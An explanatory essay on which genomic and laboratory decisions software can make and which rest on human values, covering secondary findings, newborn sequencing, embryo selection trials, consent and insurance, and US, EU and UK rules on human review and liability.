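Laboratories send sensitive results to a person for two reasons. The first is that an error would do unusual harm, which is why HudsonAlpha always ran Sanger tests on findings that could change treatment. The second is that people disagree about what the laboratory should do with a result, even if it is correct.

If software never made a mistake, nobody would need to check its variant calls. But if it found a harmful *BRCA2* variant in a newborn girl, someone would still have to decide whether to tell her parents about a cancer risk that begins in adulthood. That decision has no reference standard, so no trial can score people or software on it. A trial could measure effects on families who learn of the variant, such as anxiety and how many daughters later have screening, but people would still have to decide how much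 each effect matters.

| Result | What software can do | What people decide |
|---|---|---|
| Secondary finding | Find known harmful variants in listed genes | Which genes to list; whether the family wants to know |
| Prenatal or carrier result | Detect the variant and summarise the disease | Which conditions are serious enough to test for; what to do about a pregnancy |
| Newborn sequencing | Clear babies who have no reportable variant | Which conditions to include |
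| Unexpected parentage | Show that the DNA doesn't fit the recorded family | Whether to tell anyone, and whom |
| Result that interests an insurer | Produce the result and restrict access to it | Who may see it and use it |

### Secondary findings and the committee's vote

The ACMG publishes a minimum list of genes in which laboratories should report secondary findings. Lee, Abul-Husn and colleagues (2025), in *ACMG SF v3.3 list for reporting of secondary findings*, describe how a working group revised it. The group met at least monthly from March 2023 to July 2024, and its members included geneticists, laboratory directors, cardiologists, a bioethicist and a paediatrician who also served as a patient advocate. They considered seven genes, added three, rejected three and postponed a decision on one.

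The hardest case was *ABCD1*. Harmful variants in this gene can destroy a boy's brain function in childhood, and treatment works best at an early stage that doctors can easily miss. But after newborn screening began, the disease's estimated frequency rose from 1 in 14,000 people to 1 in 4,000, so some babies with a variant may never become ill. The group added the gene by majority decision, then voted not to report the finding in women who have only one *ABCD1* variant. Most of these women are at risk only of a condition that no treatment can slow, and the group avoids findings that are useful only for decisions about having children.

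Better data on how many boys become ill could change the decision to list the gene, but people would still have to judge whether a woman's plans for children are a good enough reason to tell her about a variant.

The group also rejected *GCK*. Variants in this gene cause mildly raised blood sugar that needs no treatment, but doctors often mistake it for ordinary diabetes and treat it. The group agreed that the gene was important but decided that preventing unnecessary treatment was outside the purpose of the list.

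Once a committee has agreed on a list, software can apply most of it. Illumina's *Incidental (secondary) findings* says that the company's Emedgene platform tags a variant if it lies in a listed gene, is already classified in a database as pathogenic or likely pathogenic, and passes limits on frequency and quality. These rules don't fully match the policy. The software doesn't tag a harmful variant that no database has classified. It also tags variants present in a single copy in every gene except *HFE*, so it would apparently tag a woman's single *ABCD1* variant, which the ACMG says not to report. For now, an analyst has to correct such mismatches, but better rules could remove them.

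The Children's Hospital of Philadelphia (CHOP, 2022) also lets families choose whether its laboratory looks for secondary findings at all. Baylor Genetics announced in *Updates to Reporting of the American College of Medical Genetics & Genomics* that, for people who had opted in, it would review the three new genes from January 2026, almost 11 months after the ACMG's board approved the list.

### Which conditions belong in newborn sequencing?

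Countries already disagree about which diseases to look for in newborns' blood. *A New Approach to Objectively Evaluate Inherited Metabolic Diseases* traces this partly to the World Health Organization's ten screening principles, published in 1968, many of which are subjective. Sequencing widens the disagreement because it can test for hundreds of conditions at once.

*Semi-automated genomic newborn screening highlights complexities in reporting* (Chowdhury, Marri and colleagues, 2026) describes how a South Australian research study chose its conditions. The team started with 605 genes from another Australian study. Local clinicians proposed 25 more, and a meeting of medical and laboratory specialists accepted eight of them. The specialists looked for early onset, a treatment that makes a real difference, and variants whose effects a laboratory can predict.

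Applying these criteria still took judgement. The specialists accepted *APOB*, a gene for inherited high cholesterol, although drug treatment starts only at age eight. They also accepted *SGSH*, the gene for a childhood brain disease whose treatments are still in trials. An international task team had recommended in *Genomic newborn screening* that public programmes include only diseases that doctors can diagnose in newborns and effectively treat or prevent in childhood. The *SGSH* disease would probably not qualify, though a research study has more freedom than a public programme.

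After people had chosen the genes, a script sorted the babies into "low chance" and "for review". In a test on 46 stored samples, the script sent all 31 patients with a reportable diagnosis to review and cleared 9 of the other 15. Because the test included only 31 such patients, the script could still miss up to about one in ten diagnoses. Among the first 100 newborns in the study, it cleared 53 of the 95 with negative results, while analysts checked every case in parallel.

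The analyst made the only miss in the stored samples. The script had flagged a variant in the gene *ETHE1*, but the analyst classified it as uncertain because the biochemical results that had led to the original diagnosis were unavailable. A newborn programme wouldn't usually have those results either.

The platform's AI ranking flagged a single harmful *BRCA2* variant in one stored sample. The study reports *BRCA2* only when both copies of the gene are damaged, which causes a serious childhood disease. The team's own filters had removed the variant, but users can't give the AI ranking a rule about inheritance, so an analyst who relied on the ranking would see results that the study had decided not to report.

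The South Australian team reported a *GCK* variant in one baby to prevent unnecessary investigations later. The ACMG group had left this gene off its list because the list was not meant to prevent overtreatment. The two groups agree about what the variant does, so neither made a factual mistake. Downie, Halliday and colleagues (2021), in *Principles of Genomic Newborn Screening Programs*, recommend that programmes choose genes transparently and reflect society's values. The South Australian team published its list and showed it to the public and patient groups, but specialists had chosen the genes.

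### Whose judgement is a severity grade?

Carrier screening tells couples whether they could have a child with a recessive disease. The ACMG recommends including only diseases of at least moderate severity, so someone has to grade how severe each disease is. In *Large Language Model Agents for Evidence Based Genetic Disease Severity Classification* (2026), Ghasemnejad, Argha and colleagues describe a system they built to grade 10,652 symptoms and other features of genetic disease.

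For each feature, the system searches the medical literature, and the language model GPT-4o reads about eight abstracts and assigns a category. Fixed rules then turn the category into a tier. Tier 1 contains intellectual disability and early death, and tier 2 includes impaired mobility. Tier 3 includes blindness and deafness if they affect quality of life, and cleft lip or palate because it interferes with feeding and speech. Tier 4 includes infertility and thick eyebrows. More rules combine a disease's features into one of four grades, from mild to profound.

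On 898 features labelled by experts, the system's category matched the experts' 90.4% of the time, compared with 73.2% for the same model without the literature. One member of the research team proposed each label, and two geneticists on the team marked whether they agreed. Because the geneticists did not label the features independently, the study can't show how often experts would have reached the same answer. Seeing a proposed label may also have made them more likely to accept it.

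The labels also depend on an earlier value judgement. The tiers come from surveys of 192 healthcare professionals, so the 90.4% measures how well software applies those professionals' ranking, not whether the ranking is right. Ghasemnejad and colleagues cite a study in which 320 expectant women and their partners gave a shortened life more weight than intellectual disability, although the professionals' framework puts both in tier 1. People who live with these conditions might rank them differently from both groups.

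Moving one feature to another tier can change a disease's grade. Under the study's rules, a disease whose only counted feature is intellectual disability is severe, but it would become moderate if a programme moved intellectual disability to tier 2. In a survey of 64 couples at risk of having an affected child, 76% of those facing a severe or profound condition had taken or planned reproductive action, compared with 22% of those facing a moderate one. The label itself may have had little effect on their decisions, because the severe diseases really are worse, but a counsellor who used the grades would describe the same disease differently after the move.

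A separate step in the system flagged 11% of its classifications for human review because the cited sources gave them too little support. This step does not catch a well-supported grade that rests on a disputed ranking, so a curator who checked only the flagged cases would miss the disagreement between parents and professionals. The system does make that disagreement easier to handle, because a programme could replace the professionals' tiers with a parents' ranking without reclassifying every feature.

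Both reasons for review apply to prenatal results. A false result could lead parents to end a healthy pregnancy, and the Madrid hospital that dropped most Sanger testing still confirms every prenatal result. When the result is correct, the laboratory can explain the disease's usual effects, but the parents decide whether to continue the pregnancy.

### Choosing an embryo

In IVF, an embryologist usually examines several embryos and chooses one to transfer first. Clinics know within weeks whether the choice led to a pregnancy, so a trial can compare people with software. *Deep learning versus manual morphology-based embryo selection in IVF* (Illingworth, Venetis and colleagues, 2024) reports such a trial of iDAScore, which scores embryos from time-lapse images.

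The trial included 1,066 women under 42 at 14 clinics in Australia and Europe, each with at least two suitable embryos. An embryologist first recorded which embryo they would choose for each woman. Each woman was then randomly assigned to receive that embryo or the one with the highest iDAScore. Neither she nor her doctor knew which method had selected the embryo.

| | iDAScore | Embryologist |
|---|---|---|
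| Clinical pregnancy | 248 of 533 (46.5%) | 257 of 533 (48.2%) |
| Live birth | 212 of 533 (39.8%) | 232 of 533 (43.5%) |
| Average time to choose | 21 seconds | 208 seconds |

The times come from a smaller comparison of 38 patients. They are totals for all of a patient's embryos, although *Automation in the IVF laboratory in 2026* gives them as times per embryo. The software therefore saves about three minutes per patient.

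Like MASAI, this was a non-inferiority trial. The team decided in advance to accept a loss of up to five percentage points in the pregnancy rate. The result was compatible with anything from 7.7 points worse to 4.3 points better, so the trial neither ruled out an unacceptable loss nor showed that the software was worse.

Illingworth and colleagues partly blame a higher pregnancy rate than they had planned for, 48.2% in the embryologist group instead of 35.4%. By a rough calculation, the higher rate would have required only about 6% more women. The larger problem was that the team chose the trial's size assuming iDAScore would raise the pregnancy rate by five percentage points. With 1,066 women, the software had to do about one point better than the embryologists for the trial to show that it wasn't much worse. If it is really 1.7 points worse, a trial would need about 7,800 women to show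 that the loss is within the allowed margin.

The two methods also picked the same embryo for 66% of the women in the software group, so any difference in pregnancies had to come from the other third. If the software lowered the pregnancy rate by 1.7 percentage points overall, it lowered it by about five points among the women for whom the two methods picked different embryos. Vitrolife funded the trial and makes the incubators used in it. Its employees helped design the trial and write the report, but independent organisations collected and analysed the data.

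A wrong ranking may do less harm than these figures suggest. *Automation in the IVF laboratory in 2026* points out that a woman whose embryos are frozen can eventually receive every viable one, so the order affects how long she waits, not her total chance of a birth. A larger trial could measure that delay, but people would still have to decide how many lost pregnancies are acceptable to save three minutes of an embryologist's time, as they did when they chose the five-point margin.

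A polygenic score adds up the small effects of many variants to estimate a person's risk of a common disease. Some companies use these scores to rank embryos. *Clinical utility of polygenic risk scores for embryo selection*, a 2023 ACMG statement by Grebe, Khushf and colleagues, concludes that clinics should not offer this service.

Most of the statement's objections concern evidence. The score for coronary artery disease is among the most predictive, yet more than half of the people in the highest-risk tenth never receive the diagnosis, while 16% of those in the lowest-risk tenth do. A trial of embryo selection would have to follow children for decades to see who developed heart disease. By then, diets and treatments might have changed so much that the result no longer applied to new embryos. Studies of siblings offer some support, because the sibling with the higher score more often gets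 the disease. But these siblings grew up in a different environment from the one today's embryos will face.

Even if the scores were perfectly accurate, parents would still have to choose between risks, because the embryo with the lowest risk of diabetes may have a higher risk of cancer. Some companies combine the scores into a single number, which means that someone has already decided how much weight to give diabetes compared with cancer. Checking the calculation would not show whether these weights match the parents' priorities, and Grebe and colleagues warn that they may not.

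In its statement, the ACMG says prenatal tests for polygenic disorders are not yet ready for clinical use, and it leaves the wider ethical questions to a discussion among patient advocates, ethicists, scientists and policymakers. Progress Educational Trust's *Why using polygenic risk scores to select embryos is bad science* reports that the European societies for human genetics and for reproductive medicine also reject selecting embryos this way. It also raises the question of what society would accept if parents could select for intelligence or against neurodiversity.

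### When the DNA doesn't fit the family

Software that analyses a child's DNA together with both parents' can show that a recorded parent is not the biological one. When Genomics England queries such a mismatch, staff at the hospital laboratory first have to rule out swapped samples. If the samples are right, the laboratory may have learned a fact about the child's parentage that the father, the child or both do not know.

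More accurate software doesn't help decide whom to tell, because the mother, the man and the child may have opposing interests, and disclosure could break up a family or put someone in danger.

Withholding a finding about paternity can also cause problems. If the tested man is not the biological father, a harmless inherited variant can look new in the child, which may wrongly be taken as evidence that it is harmful. The laboratory then has to disregard his sample, and the doctor may have to explain why the result is still uncertain. A laboratory can avoid some of these problems by telling families before the test what it will and won't disclose, and by naming the person who decides in cases the consent form doesn't cover.

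### Consent, disclosure and insurance

*Genomics workforce views on automating genomic reanalysis* reports what genetics staff think of these problems. In August 2022, King, Lynch and colleagues held six online focus groups with 21 Australian staff, 11 from clinics and 10 from laboratories. The participants discussed a proposed system that would recheck the data of undiagnosed patients and flag suspicious variants.

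The staff supported the system but considered it essential for a person to make a final check before anyone disclosed a result. One genetic pathologist wanted someone to confirm that a finding was real and mattered to the patient. Members of the public seem to want something similar. Harrison writes in *Should AI Analyse Patient Genetic Data?* that, for many focus-group participants, a difficult scenario reaffirmed the need for human oversight.

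When a family withdraws consent, checking a result's accuracy doesn't settle whether to return it. A clinical scientist described a laboratory that receives a flagged variant to assess and then learns that the family has pulled out: "we've seen this variant now, we can't unsee it." Staff felt a moral duty to return such a result, but a patient may have a right not to know. Software could make this problem rarer by checking each family's consent immediately before a run and again before an analyst opens the case. A family could still withdraw while the analyst was working, so the laboratory needs a written rule for that.

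Staff were also unsure how hard to try to find a patient who had moved. King and colleagues cite an extreme case: a British doctor spent five hours contacting hospitals in several countries to return one result. The Victorian service avoids some disputes by limiting reanalysis to the original reason for testing and letting patients opt out, but someone still has to decide when to stop looking for a patient.

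The focus groups show what worries staff but don't measure how common each view is. They discussed a hypothetical system and met before ChatGPT was released. Patients can now also bypass the laboratory. In a 2026 commentary summarised by NSGC, the American society of genetic counsellors, Finlayson and Rehm predict that patients will increasingly use consumer AI to reanalyse their own genomes. A patient who does so could, without first speaking to a counsellor, find a *BRCA2* variant that no laboratory policy would have allowed anyone to report.

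One counsellor asked when a new finding becomes part of the medical record and how it might affect a patient's insurance. Even an accurate result could make life insurance more expensive or harder to get, and a second expert opinion on the variant wouldn't prevent that. King and colleagues thought the staff's worst fears were unlikely and expected new Australian laws to stop insurers using genetic results against people.

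Professional bodies had been asking for changes. *Genetic Testing and Personal Insurance Products in Australia* (2023) called on the government to take a more active role and on insurers to ignore results from research. The Australian Academy of Health and Medical Sciences' statement *Genetic testing and life insurance* (2024) argued that reform would prevent further loss of public trust in medicine. Until the rules are clear, staff can explain the possible consequences before the test, while the patient can still decline it.

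### A reviewer can't supply missing data

Some tests work less well for people without European ancestry. Grebe and colleagues report that polygenic scores are generally most predictive in people of European ancestry, because most of the data come from them. King and colleagues cite evidence that people from ethnic minorities receive more uncertain results. According to *Globalizing newborn screening*, researchers have also collected too little data in regions where marriages between relatives, and therefore recessive diseases, are common.

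Errors are more likely for these patients, which is a good reason to review their results more carefully. But the reviewer may have no more information than the software. Suppose that 1% of a population carries a harmless variant that is rare everywhere else. If a database includes only 50 people from that population, there is about a 60% chance that none of them carries it. If none does, the software counts the variant's apparent rarity as a point toward harm, and an analyst who checks the database won't find it either. With 300 people, the chance of missing the variant falls to about 5%.

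An experienced analyst may know that the database has little data, ignore the point and ask for relatives' samples. That could prevent a false diagnosis, but the variant may stay uncertain for years. If a laboratory sends all results from an under-studied group to review, those patients also wait longer, often for the same uncertain answer. *Genomic newborn screening* recommends that programmes publish how common each variant is in different populations, which would help both analysts and software.

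Collecting the missing data requires people's agreement. Under Indigenous data governance, a community has a say, besides each person's consent, in how others collect, store and use data about its members. In the 1990s, members of the Havasupai tribe in Arizona gave blood to Arizona State University for research that they understood to be about diabetes. Researchers also used the samples to study schizophrenia and the tribe's ancient migrations. The tribe objected, and in 2010 the university paid a settlement and returned the samples.

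The Havasupai community needed a say before the research began, including over any later uses of the samples. Having an expert review each result for accuracy would not have prevented the Havasupai dispute. Software can help enforce an agreement with a community by blocking searches that the agreement doesn't allow.

State programmes also depend on trust. Chowdhury and colleagues describe standard newborn screening in Australia as trusted and nearly universal. They also see value in storing a baby's genome for life so that doctors can search it again, but some parents may dislike that. King and colleagues cite research in which the public was wary of governments and companies controlling genomic data, and warn that patients may opt out of state-run programmes. If worries about sequencing led parents to refuse the ordinary blood test too, babies would lose proven screening for more than 30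 conditions. Asking for separate consent to sequencing should reduce that risk.

### The case for written rules

One good reason to limit an individual reviewer's freedom in these decisions is that experts disagree about values at least as much as they do about variants. Ghasemnejad and colleagues cite a survey of 27 newborn sequencing programmes, which each analysed between 134 and 4,299 genes. Only 74 genes appeared in more than 80% of the programmes. Among 16 carrier screening providers in 2017, only three conditions appeared on every list.

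If each reviewer decided what to disclose, two families with the same variant could receive different answers depending on who was on duty. A written policy applied by software would treat them alike. Outsiders could also read the policy and challenge it, which is much harder with a reviewer's private judgement. Software is also cheap to rerun when the policy changes. The severity system cost about ten cents per feature, or roughly $1,100 for all 10,652.

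Case-by-case review can also delay results. Once a committee has decided for everyone whether to report a treatable disease, a baby with that disease gains nothing from waiting while the committee discusses it again. For *ABCD1*, a late result could mean that the best time for treatment has passed.

Software that applies rules consistently will also apply a bad policy to every family, and no policy covers every case. The fairest arrangement is probably for a committee that includes patients and the affected communities to set the rules in public, for software to apply them, and for a named person to handle cases that the rules don't fit, such as consent withdrawn halfway through an analysis. The committee should also regularly review a sample of findings that the software withheld, because families can't complain about the withholding of a finding they never learned of.

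## What must a person do under law and accreditation rules?

Every American laboratory that tests patients' samples has a director who is legally responsible for its results. For most tests, federal law doesn't require anyone to look at each result before the laboratory reports it, and the director decides which results need review.

### The laboratory director's duties

The Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA) set the federal rules, and the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) enforces them. *A primer on regulation of laboratory-developed testing procedures* (Leung, Caylor and colleagues, 2025) explains that genetic tests fall into CLIA's strictest category, high-complexity testing. A laboratory must measure each test's accuracy and precision before using it on patients. It must also analyse anonymised samples from an outside programme twice a year, and stop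 testing if it fails twice in a row. A laboratory that updates its analysis software may have to show that the old and new versions give matching results.

The federal rule *Standard; Laboratory director responsibilities* (eCFR) requires the director to ensure that the laboratory has verified its methods, that staff are competent, and that results go out only when the system is working properly. The director can delegate these tasks but remains responsible for them. One person may direct up to five laboratories and needs to visit each only once every six months, so the director isn't expected to handle every case.

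The director must also state in writing what each staff member may do and whether a supervisor or the director must review results before the laboratory reports them. This requirement matters most for automation. It dates from 1992 and doesn't mention AI, but it is broad enough to let a director allow verified software to release some results. The laboratory would still need experts, because it must offer doctors advice on what a result means for a particular patient.

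CLIA is stricter about tissue and cervical smears. The person who examined a tissue sample and made the diagnosis must authorise the report. A pathologist must confirm every abnormal smear, and the laboratory must re-read at least 10% of the cases that its cytoscreeners called negative. This re-reading resembles the audits of released results described earlier, except that it checks people's work.

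### What accreditation and New York add

Many genetics laboratories also have accreditation from the College of American Pathologists (CAP), which inspects laboratories on CMS's behalf. CAP requires evidence of clinical validity, meaning that a test correctly identifies people who have the condition, whereas CLIA requires only that the test measure accurately. CAP's molecular pathology checklist has also required the director or a qualified deputy to review and sign final reports that involve interpretation, which includes exome reports. This means a person must approve each case, but they don't have to review the variants that the filters removed.

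The College of American Pathologists (CAP) included a disclaimer about AI in its 2025 checklists, released that December. In CAP's podcast *Essential checklist updates for laboratory accreditation* (2025), the pathologist Earle Collum explains that the disclaimer bars laboratories from using AI to rework the text of the checklists, which CAP regards as valuable intellectual property. It is not a rule about testing, though it is easy to mistake for one.

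Other changes in the same edition do affect laboratories that use AI. *2025 checklist* (Newitt, 2026) describes a new requirement that laboratories identify, control and monitor risks in advance, starting when they introduce a new method, instrument or workflow. Laboratories that read slides on screen must track scanning failures and compare diagnoses made from the image with those made from the glass slide. According to Newitt (2026), the revised section on remote work describes pathologists or other qualified staff interpreting the data.

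Furtado, Ikemura and colleagues report in *General Applicability of Existing College of American Pathologists Accreditation Requirements* that accreditation rules specific to machine learning were still at an early stage in April 2025. They found that CAP's general requirements for validation and quality management could guide laboratories in the meantime, including those that use machine learning for variant calling.

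New York State goes further than CLIA by approving laboratory-developed tests itself. Leung and colleagues note that this applies to any test on a New York resident, even at a laboratory in another state. The new pathology standards in the New York State Department of Health's *Clinical Laboratory Standards of Practice* (2026), in effect since February, cover scanned slides but not genomics. A laboratory must show that a licensed pathologist can reach a result from the digital image, and the director must approve that validation. The pathologist must also be able to have a slide rescanned. These requirements imply that a pathologist reads the slide, but they regulate image quality and not how closely the pathologist looks at it.

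### When software counts as a medical device

CLIA covers laboratories, while the FDA covers medical devices. Whether software is a device depends on its intended use, which in turn depends on how its maker designs, describes and markets it. A program sold to interpret patients' data is often a device. A company that labels its product for research only cannot legally promote it for diagnosis.

Human review can affect whether a program is legally a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that advises health professionals, provided they can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The exemption doesn't cover software that analyses medical images or signals from diagnostic instruments, so software that reads mammograms is a device even if radiologists check its results. A tool that gathers published evidence on a variant and leaves the classification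 to an analyst is more likely to qualify.

Most genetic tests are laboratory-developed tests, which a laboratory designs and runs itself. An FDA-approved test also becomes a laboratory-developed test if a laboratory modifies it. For decades the FDA said it could regulate these tests as medical devices, but it mostly chose not to. In May 2024 it issued a rule to end that policy. The rule added the words "including when the manufacturer of these products is a ..." to the FDA's definition of diagnostic products. A federal court in Texas struck down the rule on 31 March 2025. The FDA did not appeal, and it removed the added words in September 2025.

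The FDA's notice of the change, *Medical Devices; Laboratory Developed Tests; Implementation of Vacatur* (2025), estimates that losing the rule would save about $1.4 billion a year but forgo benefits worth about $3.7 billion. The ranges overlap and the estimates leave out any effect on innovation, but by the central estimates, the rule's benefits would have exceeded its costs.

After the ruling, the FDA still has authority over software that companies sell to laboratories. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *Oversight of Laboratory Developed Tests One Year After ACLA v. FDA* (2026), software within a laboratory-developed test may also count as a device in its own right. The firm expects the FDA to enforce this narrowly, mainly where a product is clearly a device or could lead to serious misdiagnosis. In practice, a classifier that a company sells may need FDA clearance, while a laboratory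 that builds a similar one for its own reports mostly has to satisfy CLIA, its accreditor and its state.

The rules are less clear for a company that receives a patient's DNA data over the internet and returns an interpretation. In July 2026, CMS and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention asked for public comment on whether such "data-only facilities" need CLIA certificates, and on AI's role in interpreting results. The request created no new duties, as Innolitics' *CMS Is Reopening the Boundary Between AI Medical-Device Software and Clinical Laboratories* (2026) points out. A bill that Representative Neal Dunn introduced in May 2026 would declare that laboratory-developed tests are not devices and would expand CLIA to cover them more fully. The bill will lapse if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

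### Human oversight in the European Union

The main duties in the EU's AI Act apply to systems that it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and stay aware of automation bias. A separate article requires hospitals and other users to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

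Article 14 of the EU AI Act ties the amount of human oversight to the system's risk, autonomy and setting. It requires people to check individual results only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where at least two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. It has no similar rule for diagnoses, so the Act seems to allow a system to release results without a person approving each one, if staff monitor the system and can intervene.

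European data protection law may set a further limit. It gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. Whether a normal screening result counts as such a decision is debatable.

### Which date applies to diagnostic software?

The European Union AI Act's duties for high-risk systems have not started yet. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law amending the Act, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in listed fields such as employment and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. The later date normally applies to diagnostic software.

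The in vitro diagnostics regulation (IVDR) covers tests on samples from the body, including software that interprets DNA, and the medical devices regulation covers software that reads mammograms. Under either law, an AI product is high-risk if an independent "notified body" has to assess it before sale. The law firm Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* reports that this includes the vast majority of AI medical devices and diagnostics. For a commercial variant classifier or mammogram reader, the high-risk rules therefore almost always apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than originally planned.

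Manufacturers will have to comply with the AI Act as well as the device laws. The trade association MedTech Europe (2026) had argued for handling the AI requirements through the device laws alone. The EU accepted the equivalent approach for machinery but not for medical technology. The requirements may still change before 2028, because the European Commission can remove duplicate duties and proposed in December 2025 to make the device laws the main framework.

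Some software may not have to meet the high-risk duties. A system on the market before the deadline is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. If it is intended for public authorities, however, its provider and users must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same, and this may apply to software for some public hospitals. The IVDR also lets health institutions make tests for their own use without a notified body, so software that a hospital laboratory builds for itself appears to fall outside the high-risk class. Laboratory-developed tests in the United States similarly fall outside most FDA oversight.

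Until 2028, European laboratories work mainly under the device laws and their accreditation. ISO 15189, the international standard for medical laboratories, explicitly allows automated review and release. Under the standard, the laboratory must validate and approve the release criteria beforehand and be able to suspend automated release quickly.

The United Kingdom has no equivalent of the AI Act and regulates diagnostic software under its own medical device rules. But it is stricter than the AI Act on medical images made with radiation, because a person must evaluate each one. This requirement prevents ChestLink from being used without human review in Britain, and it appears to prevent screening programmes there from leaving mammograms unread by a person. It doesn't apply to blood or DNA tests.

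### What professional bodies expect

Professional bodies generally ask more of the individual expert than the law does. The National Society of Genetic Counselors (2026) states that counsellors remain responsible when they use AI, and that they should disclose its use, verify its information and validate clinical interpretations. To check a variant's classification, a counsellor needs the evidence behind it as well as the AI's summary, because the summary can make sense even when the classification is wrong.

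CAP told a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives in a statement on 3 February 2026: "AI tools make predictions. Pathologists make diagnoses." CAP Today (2026) reports that CAP argued that AI works best when it gives pathologists extra information, and that local pathologists are best placed to evaluate a system because performance depends on each laboratory's own data. The second argument has good support, since several systems described earlier did worse after a change of scanner or hospital. But it is a reason for experts to test and monitor the system, not to review every case. CAP also represents pathologists, who have a professional interest in keeping control of diagnosis.

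The slogan doesn't describe all of medicine, either. No doctor has to confirm a negative result from IDx-DR, the retinal screening system.

### Who is liable for an error that a reviewer approved?

Suppose software classifies a harmful *BRCA1* variant as benign, a laboratory geneticist approves the report, and the patient later develops a cancer that she could have prevented. Under CLIA, the director is responsible to the regulator for how the laboratory worked, even if someone else signed the report. Separately, the patient could usually bring several kinds of claim for damages, though the details vary by country.

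| Who might be liable | Basis of the claim | When the claim is strongest |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer, and usually the employer | Negligence | The evidence in front of the reviewer showed the error, and a careful professional would have noticed |
| Laboratory | Negligence in testing or supervising the system | The laboratory never tested the software on this type of variant, or gave reviewers too little time |
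| Software maker | Product liability or negligence | The software had a defect that the reviewer had no way of seeing |

More than one party may have to pay damages. The software's maker may still be liable if a reviewer approved the result, and a reviewer who ignored an obvious conflict in the evidence isn't excused because the program was faulty. Contracts can also divide the cost between the laboratory and its supplier, unless the laboratory built the software itself.

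Claims against software makers in the EU should become easier under a new product liability directive, which expressly treats software as a product. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured patient has to prove a defect and the harm it caused, but not that the maker was careless.

### When a signature adds no check

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. A laboratory reviewer can easily end up in that position when the supplier's terms and the laboratory's policy both require a professional to verify every result, but the reviewer has only a few minutes per case. If an error gets through, both organisations can blame the reviewer who signed off on the result.

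A director who signs 60 reports in a six-hour day has six minutes for each. In that time, the director can notice that a report contradicts itself or doesn't match the patient's symptoms, but can't repeat an analysis that takes hours or search for a variant that the software discarded. By signing, the director becomes responsible for errors that nobody could have found in that time. The signature may also make the laboratory less safe if managers count it as a safeguard and cut back on audits.

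Naming a responsible person gives patients someone to complain to, and a director who must answer for errors has a strong motive to insist on proper testing. CLIA achieves much of this without a signature on every result, by making the laboratory director responsible for the whole system. A signature on each report adds protection only if the signer has enough time and evidence to judge the report, and the authority to stop it from going out.
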